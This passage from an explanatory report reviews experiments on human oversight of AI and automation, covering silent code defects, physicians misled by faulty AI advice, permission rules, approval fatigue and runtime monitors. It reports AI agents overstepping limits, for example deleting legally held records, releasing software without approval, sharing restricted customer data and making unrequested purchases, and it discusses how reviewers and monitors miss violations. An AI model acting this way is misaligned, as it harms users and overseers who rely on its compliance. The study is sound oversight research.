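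Five people produced a result that revealed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Similarly, Manzey and colleagues' participants opened the correct reading in the life-support system but failed to take it in.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. Participants then corrected 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked no more often than before but recognised more of the defects. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice with the tasks may also account for some of the gain, as there was no comparison group without the feedback.

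### Why confidence did not work as a warning

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met every requirement. Of the 43 silent defects that got through, 34 (79%) came with a rating of 4 or 5, so a second check of only the programs rated 3 or lower would have skipped these 34. People who had corrected the defect were only slightly more confident than those who had missed it, averaging 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second.

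Low confidence can be a sign of a missed violation only if something about the violation makes the person less sure. In this experiment, correct programs and silently defective ones all passed the checks and looked plausible, just as the warehouse robot's log showed the same entries whichever aisle it used. Someone who never tested a refund had seen nothing to cause doubt. Dissanayake and colleagues found that less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, and that confidence barely changed after people learned how their first programs had done.

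*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar pattern in an experiment where clinicians used an AI aid to diagnose autism. They diagnosed correctly 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40% when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the aid than without it, but their confidence did not depend on whether the aid was right.

Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when researchers compared each person's ratings across tasks, because people use such scales differently. Sixteen people corrected one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they corrected the defect.

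People spent 10.8 minutes on average on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have found the rest. The slower tasks also did not have higher success rates. The timetable task took 8.7 minutes on average and one person in 12 corrected it, while the billing task took 6.1 minutes and nine in 12 corrected it.

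The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished a successful check from a failed one. Typing was a better indicator, as people who corrected a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, while those who missed it spent 43%.

### One correct task after a visible failure

A visible failure may make people check the next piece of work more carefully. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible one, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

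The second figure comes from six people. Even if their 11 attempts count as independent, a single success is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 41%. The test that allows for several attempts per person gives p = 0.046, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. Only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups, although the difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

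They interpret the result as renewed attention that fades quickly, but the rest of their data fits this poorly. People corrected about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, detection should have returned to roughly that level, but it fell to 9%. Perhaps one success straight after a failure reassures people so much that they check less than they did at the start. With six people, it is more likely that chance exaggerated the drop.

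### A heart-sound classifier that got steadily worse

When a system deteriorates, the sign is a pattern across many cases rather than a single silent defect. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice such a pattern. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave a recommendation on every recording.

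The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, a figure based on published results for a real system. But they had edited the recommendations by hand so that the system was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the audio, which gave physicians another sign that something was wrong.

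Physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make people use the advice to test their own answer instead of just adopting it. In this experiment it did not improve accuracy, and in the last block these physicians did worse than those who saw the recommendation first (52% against 65%).

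The accuracy of the physicians' first answers stayed about the same throughout, so tiredness is a poor explanation. From the second block onwards, their first answers were better than their final ones, because they often abandoned a right answer. Schlicker and colleagues noticed that the physicians' confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system, and tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

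A short calculation shows how reasonable that doubt could be. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the system is right 96% of the time, and has no reason to think that the two tend to make the same mistakes. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

(0.2 × 0.96) / (0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 0.86

It is therefore sensible for the physician to defer to the system in any single disagreement, but frequent disagreement is a warning sign. A physician and a system of these abilities should disagree on about two recordings in ten. If every recommendation is wrong, they will disagree on about eight. If the system were as good as advertised, that would happen by chance in fewer than one block in 5,000. A physician who forms an opinion before seeing the recommendation can notice this pattern, but only by counting the disagreements.

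Hospital software could keep count more easily than a busy physician. Schlicker and colleagues recommend something similar, with hospitals and developers sharing responsibility and using tools that track shifts across many cases. In their experiment, the blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which of the two caused the final drop. Real systems may also fail less completely, which would make the pattern harder to see.

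### Trained physicians and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Unlike the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, who had little preparation for overseeing an AI system, they had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in its recommendations for three of the cases.

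*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the planted errors as clinically significant and subtle, but ones that trained doctors should have been able to identify. Physicians could also use conventional diagnostic resources, and consulting ChatGPT was optional. About 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

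Assessors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group given accurate advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18 points.

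These averages cover all six cases, including the three on which both groups had accurate advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the overall score. The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, not whether physicians would have done better with no advice.

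Professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

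A larger follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that physicians do better when they are shown which advice to doubt. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, but the traffic light probably accounts for most of the improvement, because the physicians in the heart-sound study also saw an accuracy figure and it seems, if anything, to have misled them.

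### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

All of these people judged the AI's work with limited time or limited sources. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead gave people about 20 minutes of web research per question and found that this made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

The study is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In its main experiment, 106 freelance workers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they first estimated which answer was right, then read an answer written by GPT-4, and then did their research. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

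After their research, participants answered 74% of the questions correctly. They could have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, and this group scored 73%. The researchers offered later participants a $15 bonus per correct answer, but people still grew more confident in wrong answers.

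Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirming any part of an answer made people more confident in the whole answer. GPT-4's answer to a translation question might explain four phrases. Someone who looks up three and finds them correct will feel reassured, but has learned almost nothing if the choice depends on the fourth. The programmers who reran the supplied billing example made the same kind of check. Participants' research still had some value, since they moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right.

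Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but their scores were more spread out than those of the main groups, as one would expect if GPT-4's answers pulled people towards the same conclusions. That would make the check less valuable, because a supervisor who shares the system's mistakes cannot catch them.

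In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people could question a language model freely. They answered correctly 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Showing people the model's arguments for both possible answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

### How the experiments differ

The four main experiments differ in what a careful person could have noticed and in how many errors the researchers planted.

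| Experiment | Sign of the error | Evidence besides the AI's answer | Share of AI outputs with planted or known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | None for silent defects; failed check and comment for visible ones | Written requirements, the code and test runs | One third silent, one third visible |
| Schlicker and colleagues | None at first; mismatched sound and picture in the last block | The physician's own hearing | Half, rising from 10% to 100% |
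| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | None | Case description and conventional diagnostic resources | Half, in the group with errors |
| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | None | The web | One quarter |

A visible sign made the most difference when it pointed to a particular output. The failed checks in the coding experiment did this, and because participants could not hand a program over until the checks passed, the checks detected most of the problems. The mismatched pictures in the heart-sound experiment showed that something was wrong, but not which answers to distrust. Even with these pictures, most physicians did not report a decline in the system.

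People had independent evidence available in every experiment but often failed to benefit from it. The quality of the evidence mattered, since a test run of the billing program gives a definite answer, whereas a physician who hears a murmur may be mistaken. Timing also mattered, because the freelancers searched with GPT-4's answer already in mind. Yet the heart-sound physicians who formed their own view first still gave it up. Evidence seems to help most when it can settle the question by itself and the person knows in advance which result would count against the AI.

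People can also see contradictory evidence repeatedly without changing their minds. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, doctors judged a treatment for an invented disease after an AI system had labelled patients as highly sensitive or less sensitive to it. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports that the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. In a second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors did not notice. They had no information about whether the system had been validated, and may have assumed that it had.

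The planted errors were far more common than errors would be in a system that people choose to keep using. The physicians believed their heart-sound classifier erred in 4% of cases, but in the experiment it erred in 50%. Researchers plant many errors to keep the number of tasks manageable. With one error per 100 tasks, the coding experiment would have needed thousands of tasks to collect 71 silent defects.

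### When violations are rarer than in the experiments

None of these studies changed only the frequency of errors, so none gives a detection rate for rare violations. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share of them. The 39% from the coding experiment is therefore probably optimistic for everyday work, even for defects of the same difficulty. Experts working on a familiar system could do better, but nearly everyone would still miss a defect as hard to spot as the one in the timetable.

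Rare defects also weaken the case for checking carefully, as with the pump that seldom fails. Suppose a careful check takes five minutes longer than a casual one. If a third of the tasks contain a silent defect, as in the coding experiment, the extra time comes to 15 minutes per defect. If one task in 100 contains one, it comes to more than eight hours, even if the careful check catches them all. Many people would reasonably stop checking carefully. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they had checked a system's work at first but, once it was doing well, decided to "let it do it."

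When people can overrule a system that is usually right, they can introduce more errors than they correct. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the system was wrong on one in ten recordings, but physicians using it were wrong on almost two in ten. Even if they never corrected any of the system's errors, they must have rejected nearly one in ten of its correct recommendations. Suppose physicians reject correct advice at that rate from a system that is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 cases, they would introduce about 94 errors and could remove at most ten. They might overrule a better system less often, but even if they caught every one of its errors, they would have to reject correct advice about a tenth as often to break even. A supervisor who passes doubtful cases to a second reader avoids some of this harm, but low base rates of error will produce false alarms.

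Supervisors at work would also get less feedback than the programmers got in the laboratory. The programmers did better in the second round, after the researchers had told them which of their programs had failed. A supervisor who misses a silent violation at work is not told about it, and may take the absence of complaints as proof that the checking was good enough.

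## Tests of displays, permissions and questioning as aids to the supervisor

### Drawing the limits on the screen

Most displays show the state of a system, so the supervisor has to work out how close it is to breaking a rule. An ecological interface shows the limits directly. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced the approach for process control in 1992. The designer maps how the system's purpose depends on physical laws and how those depend on particular equipment, then shows these links on the screen.

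In *Ecological interface design*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) tested an ecological interface for air traffic control, where aircraft at the same altitude must stay at least five nautical miles apart. When the controller selects an aircraft, a circular diagram shows every heading and speed it could take. Triangles cover the combinations that would bring it too close to a neighbour. If the tip of the arrow for its current course lies inside a triangle, the controller can see, minutes in advance, that the two aircraft will break the separation rule unless one of them changes course.

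A wider triangle also means that the other aircraft is closer. The forbidden zone around a neighbour has a radius of five nautical miles, so from a distance of d miles it spans an angle of 2 arcsin(5/d). That is 60 degrees at 10 miles and about 14 degrees at 40.

The experiment examined what happens when the diagram is wrong. Radar supplied the aircraft positions on the screen, but the triangles came from the aircraft's own broadcasts, which field studies have found to be off by as much as 7.5 nautical miles. A triangle drawn from a late broadcast no longer points at its aircraft, and may leave a gap that looks safe but leads to a violation. If a neighbouring aircraft is flying across the line of sight, a 7.5-mile lag shifts its triangle by about 37 degrees at a distance of 10 miles, but by less than 9 degrees at 50 miles, a shift Borst and colleagues consider too small to notice.

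Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology took part. They knew the diagram well, but none had worked as a controller. Half of them had an extra feature that highlighted an aircraft when they clicked its triangle, and a triangle when they pointed at its aircraft. The experiment therefore compared two ecological interfaces, so it cannot show whether either is better than an ordinary radar screen. Automation proposed a course for one aircraft at a time and carried it out after 30 seconds unless the participant responded, which is a human-on-the-loop arrangement. In the scenarios with a fault, three of the four proposals were wrong.

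People with the highlighting were better at naming the faulty aircraft and explaining the error in complex traffic (p = 0.046), but not significantly better in simple traffic. The highlighting did not significantly increase the number of wrong proposals that people rejected, and both groups often accepted wrong proposals.

Many of these acceptances did not mean agreement. Either button gave the participant manual control of the aircraft, and 10 of the 16 used the buttons mainly for that, often pressing "accept" and then flying the aircraft their own way. An investigator who had only the log would conclude that these participants had approved the faulty advice. Others mistook the fault for mere inefficiency, accepted the proposal and adjusted it, and had to correct the course again later.

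Borst and colleagues see a dilemma in these results. An interface that shows every workable course helps people judge the machine's proposal, but it also gives them more reasons to prefer another course when the proposal is sound. Only three participants discovered the quickest way to use the feature, which was to click the triangles nearest the proposed course first, and two of those three rejected most of the faulty advice. Teaching this method might help more than the feature alone, though three people are too few to establish this.

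### Showing what changed during an absence

A supervisor who returns from another job must work out what happened in the meantime. In *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (2018), Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen tested an aid for this on a simulated dynamic positioning system, which uses thrusters to hold a ship in place at sea. Participants monitored nine readings, such as wind strength, thruster power and distance from the set position. When a reading moved by more than a fixed amount within five seconds, the aid put an arrow beside it that stayed on the screen even if the reading settled.

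The 22 participants were new to the work. In half of the scenarios, they spent about two minutes on an unrelated task before a loud alarm called them back. They then had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel.

| Condition | Correct responses | Time to a correct response | Mental effort (0–150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted, no aid | 80% | 14.6 s | 50 |
| Uninterrupted, with aid | 70% | 14.8 s | 53 |
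| Interrupted, no aid | 58% | 26.4 s | 79 |
| Interrupted, with aid | 78% | 23.9 s | 67 |

After an interruption, the arrows brought accuracy back to about the level of people who had watched throughout, but saved only 2.5 seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the arrows showed people what had changed but did not help them recall what they had been doing. The simulation treated a 10-metre error as exceeding the limit. A vessel drifting at half a metre per second would move 12 metres while an interrupted supervisor with the aid decided, compared with 7 metres for one who never looked away.

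The aid did not help people who had not been interrupted, and their drop from 80% to 70% was not statistically significant. An aid that appears only after an absence might therefore be better than one that is always on, but the experiment did not test that design.

Participants knew from the alarm exactly when to look, so the experiment measured how well they understood a situation after being alerted. The result is therefore limited evidence about violations that set off no alarm. The arrows also worked correctly every time. A supervisor who came to rely on them could miss a reading that drifted too slowly to trigger one, much as people in the life-support experiments followed the wrong diagnoses.

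### Feeling the machine's commands

People who steer by hand know what they have just told the machine to do, but a supervisor usually sees only the result, which comes later. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tried to close this gap by letting supervisors feel the commands through a moving joystick.

In the task, an operator used a joystick to set the speed of a cursor and follow one of three moving targets. The supervisor had to say which target the operator was following at each moment. When the operator switched targets, the joystick moved at once, but the cursor took time to change position. In a simulation, an observer who used both the joystick command and the cursor's position estimated the target's path with about 30% less error than one who used only the position.

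Ten people then did the task in three ways. They were right 88.3% of the time with a hand on the moving joystick, 84.7% when they could only see it move, and 86.6% when it stayed still and displayed no commands. Only the difference between feeling and seeing was statistically significant. Feeling the joystick move added 1.7 percentage points compared with the still joystick, or about a second and a half of correct answers in a 90-second trial. Several people said they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting, so touch may have helped partly because it left their eyes free.

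An experimenter stood in for the automation and followed the targets less accurately in the two conditions with a moving joystick, which could have hidden some of the benefit. The task tested whether people could recognise what a machine was aiming at, and none of the targets was forbidden. Knowing a machine's aim early would help a supervisor whose vehicle is starting to turn into a closed road, but an AI agent that edits files has no continuous steering command for its supervisor to feel.

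### Showing an agent's goals and reasoning

Designers have proposed displays that explain a machine's plan. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a common scheme with three levels. The first shows the agent's current goal, state and intended action. The second adds the reasoning behind the action and the limits the agent took into account. The third adds the expected outcome, the chance of failure and any uncertainty in the prediction.

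Such a display can reveal a violation only if it includes the relevant fact, such as the warehouse robot's planned route.

*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* reports a test of reasoning displays in a simulated military convoy of three vehicles. A planning agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes and was right 66% of the time. Participants had to reject its wrong suggestions while they watched for threats and kept in touch with their commanders.

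More explanation did not always improve supervision. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used eye movements and responses to interpret the errors. They concluded that people who saw no reasoning were probably complacent, while those who saw the most were probably overwhelmed by its amount or type. In a related analysis, *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), added information increased both effort and complacent behaviour. A supervisor can therefore work harder but check less if the effort goes into reading the explanation.

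In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), a simpler display let professional controllers trace an agent's puzzling decision to a specific misjudgement. The controllers watched two agents manage simulated traffic and commented aloud on which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. In one case they judged an agent too cautious about a faster aircraft behind a slower one, because the difference in speed was only 12 knots and the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to close five nautical miles. However, the sessions collected comments to improve the design and did not measure how many errors the controllers missed, and excess caution does not break any separation rule.

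Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues note in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (2025), a review of 12 articles, that a transparent interface does not by itself let the supervisor intervene. Permission systems give the supervisor some power to do so.

### Rules that users write in advance

An AI agent can ask its user to approve each action, but this produces many requests. Users can instead write standing rules, for example that an agent may always read a calendar but never delete a file. In a preregistered August 2026 study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan tested whether such rules protect people better.

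The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a scripted agent through one simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven were overreaches, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight and referred the other ten to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

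| | User decides every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among people who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point difference between the rule-writing and model-review groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

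Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which deferred the decision. Users then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The missed opportunity was clearest with private information, where every action was an overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They could not have known when they wrote the rule that every such action would be an overreach.

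Users with "ask" rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Part of this gap could come from selection, because the most cautious people chose "never" and so did not see some requests. But selection cannot explain the whole gap, because 60% of the overreaching actions in the rules group went ahead even if we count every action that "never" rules blocked as a refusal. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already taken precautions, but the study did not test this.

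In the second group, the model had referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, yet users still approved 46% of them. Better detection would not have helped, because the users who approved these actions either did not recognise the overreach or did not mind it.

Whether an approved overreach is a violation depends on who has the right to approve it. Calling the airport to confirm a flight went beyond the request, but 30 of the 34 people who decided every action allowed it, and many may have been glad of the call. The owner of an account can consent to such an action, but an employee who supervises a company's agent cannot waive a customer's privacy rights by clicking "approve". Consent does not explain all the approvals, though. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted an assistant to handle some of the same actions, and those in the rules group later approved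 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had said it should never take.

People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so their reports did not indicate how much got through. Yan suggests that interfaces show users examples of what "ask" will send back to them before they choose it, and offer narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. A rule also works only if the software recognises which actions it covers. In a separate test, Yan's prototype would have failed to stop 14% of the tools in a category the user had forbidden.

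The session took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk. The four categories were broad, and finer ones might have led people to write firmer rules.

### Asking an agent for its reasons

A supervisor can also question the agent while it works. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, a study of November 2026, tested how an agent's behaviour changes with the user's replies. They gave agents three tasks that were impossible to finish without breaking a documented rule:

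- bringing a record store under its size limit, when this required deleting records under a legal hold;
- releasing software without the release manager's approval;
- sending a partner a customer list that included people whose data the company could not share.

The agent could always stop and report the problem. In most conditions, extra instructions urged it to keep going until it had finished. When there was no user, three open-weight models broke the rules in 69% of runs with these instructions and 39% without them.

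Scripts played the users at each checkpoint. A silent user sent a note saying there was no response, an assenting user told the agent to continue, and a delegating user expressed trust and told it to handle the matter. A questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. The table gives the share of runs with a violation for the same three models.

| Task | Silent | Assenting | Delegating | Questioning |
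|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting records | 37.5% | 35.4% | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| Releasing software | 68.8% | 85.4% | 95.8% | 70.8% |
| Sharing customer data | 35.4% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All tasks | 47.2% | 48.6% | 65.3% | 41.7% |

Models broke rules in an average of 53.7% of runs with the three quiet users, 12 percentage points more than with the questioning user. Much of that difference comes from the delegating user. With the silent and assenting users together, the average was 47.9%, and the remaining gap of six points could easily be due to chance, based on a simple test that ignores differences between tasks and models. Questioning led to clearly fewer violations than silence only in the task about deleting records. The evidence that expressing trust is risky is therefore stronger than the evidence that asking for reasons is better than saying nothing. A commercial model broke rules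 much less often, in 2.1% of runs with the questioning user and 6.2% with the delegating user.

These figures measure prevention rather than detection, because the scripted user never read the agent's answer or compared it with the rules, and sent a brief approval whatever the answer was. An approval step held the agent's first change to a file or database for sign-off, but did not block violations. Software then inspected the final state of the files to see whether the agent had broken a rule. The fall from 65.3% to 41.7% means that agents committed fewer violations, but does not show how many a person would have noticed. The experiment produced no hits or false alarms from which to calculate a supervisor's sensitivity (d').

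Preventing violations is still valuable, especially silent ones, because it works even if nobody would have found them. It may not require a person. Lee and colleagues also told agents to keep written notes of the basis for each decision. With no user present, this reduced the violation rate from 51.4% to 35.4% across three models, one of them the commercial model. A questioning user reduced the rate to 25.0% in the same models. One model kept the notes in all 48 runs and broke the rules just as often as before, so the existence of a written justification is weak evidence of compliance.

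### Approval fatigue

Answering frequent questions and approval requests takes effort, and people who receive too many may stop reading them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests can make people less careful until review becomes a reflex, possibly long before any failure reveals the problem. Developers call this approval fatigue.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewers who tire to argue that asking a person more often can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, of which 10 are violations. One filter sends the reviewer the 50 most suspicious actions, including 8 of the violations, and an alert reviewer catches 90% of those 8, or about 7. Another filter sends all 500 actions. If the reviewer is then so tired that they catch only half the violations, they stop 5. The second filter stops more violations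 only if the reviewer catches more than 72% of them.

How fast real reviewers tire cannot be determined from the model and has to be measured. Yan's participants blocked the most overreach when they had to decide every action, but that meant only 18 decisions, and a programmer may face more than that in an hour.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than its user can review them, and the user also has their own work to do. The user starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan. With less practice at the underlying work, the user also becomes worse at judging it, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators.

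Mitchell and colleagues' most distinctive claim is that training could make careful review even harder, without anyone intending it. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user's approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later versions of the agent will produce more of them. They present this as a potential loop and did not test for it experimentally. Some of their evidence for declining skills is also indirect, such as users' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

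They propose remedies for both developers and employers. The experiments described so far are relevant to several of these remedies, though they usually address a slightly different question.

| Proposal | Related evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | This form of cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment |
| The agent waits for approval before consequential steps | Yan's participants approved 40% of overreaching actions when they decided every one |
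| Rules limit what the agent may do alone | They gave weaker protection in Yan's study, where most rules said "ask" |
| Prompts ask reviewers what their approval rests on | Lee and colleagues put a similar question to agents, not to reviewers |
| Employers track how long reviews take | Programmers spent longer on defects they resolved, but that time included the repair |
| Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | Bainbridge proposed the same for plant operators but did not test it |

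Other proposals include enforced breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to remove targets that reward volume, like those Robodebt's staff worked under, and to stop people from giving approvals they benefit from. They recommend combining several measures, but report no trial of a combination.

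They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people fail to improve with practice. The programmers in the coding experiment improved after learning which defects they had missed. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to follow reviewers for months and test them regularly on errors of equal difficulty, with and without feedback.

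Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well on what is measured. If an employer counts how often reviewers ask for more evidence, reviewers can raise the count by opening files they do not read.

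## Automated monitors, planted test cases and outside inspection

Because reviewers can tire or skim, they can leave clear-cut rules to a runtime monitor, which is software that checks every measurement it receives. The monitor applies only the rules people have written, and only to the data they have connected to it.

### From a written rule to a running check

Suppose the warehouse robot must always keep at least 2 metres from people. An engineer first chooses a measurement that stands for the rule, here the distance d between the robot and the nearest person its sensors detect. The next step is a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements that change over time:

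G (d − 2 ≥ 0)

G means "at every moment", as in the formula for diagnosability. The monitor calculates the margin, d − 2, for each new reading. If the measured distances are 5, 3.1, 2.4 and 1.8 metres, the margins are 3, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.2 metres. Because the rule must hold at every moment, the margin for the whole run is the smallest of these, −0.2 metres, so the robot has broken the rule by 20 centimetres. If the robot then backs away to 4 metres, the margin for the run is still −0.2 metres.

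A monitor with only a yes-or-no output would have reported no violation until the fourth reading. One that reports the margin would have shown at the third reading that it was 40 centimetres and shrinking.

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) set out how to calculate margins for longer rules. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Suppose people keep walking up to the robot while it is parked, and the monitor reports a violation each time. The engineer could change the rule to "at least 2 metres away, or moving at no more than 0.1 metres per second". If the robot was standing still at the fourth reading, the second part has a margin of 0.1 metres per second, so the robot has kept the new rule even though the distances are the same. The sign of the combined margin is still reliable, but its size is hard to interpret because it mixes metres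 with metres per second.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In runtime assurance, a monitor switches control from the main controller to a simple backup that engineers have verified. It does this before the system reaches the limit, because an alarm at the moment of violation would come too late to prevent it. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known design of this kind, called Simplex, in 2001. The main controller can be a learned program that nobody fully understands, because the safety proof has to cover only the switching rule and the backup.

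For the warehouse robot, the backup could simply brake. Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres per second and can slow by 2 metres per second every second, so it takes one second and 1 metre to stop. If the monitor reads the distance ten times a second, the robot may travel 0.2 metres before the monitor reacts. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at 3.2 metres to keep the robot 2 metres from someone who is standing still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.65 metres in those 1.1 seconds, so the switching distance rises to 4.85 metres. At that distance, the robot will also brake for many people who would never have come close.

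The proof holds only under its assumptions. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, and if it switched at 3.2 metres, it stops 1 metre from the person.

Braking works as a backup because a parked robot is usually harmless. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup has to keep it flying. The nearest equivalent to braking for an AI agent is to suspend it and withdraw its permissions, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies.

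### Shared blind spots

A monitor that uses the system's own sensors misses whatever they miss. If a robot's camera fails to detect a person in dark clothing, the robot keeps driving, and the monitor calculates a safe distance based on someone farther away.

Suppose the camera misses one person in 1,000. A monitor that uses the same camera misses the same people, so it adds no protection in those cases. If a separate sensor also misses one person in 1,000 and fails independently of the camera, both will miss only one person in a million. But if dust causes a tenth of each sensor's misses and always affects both at once, both will miss about one person in 10,000. The second sensor still helps, but both miss the same person a hundred times more often than they would if their failures were independent. A pressure mat in the floor would probably be a better addition than another camera, because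 dust and dark clothing do not affect it.

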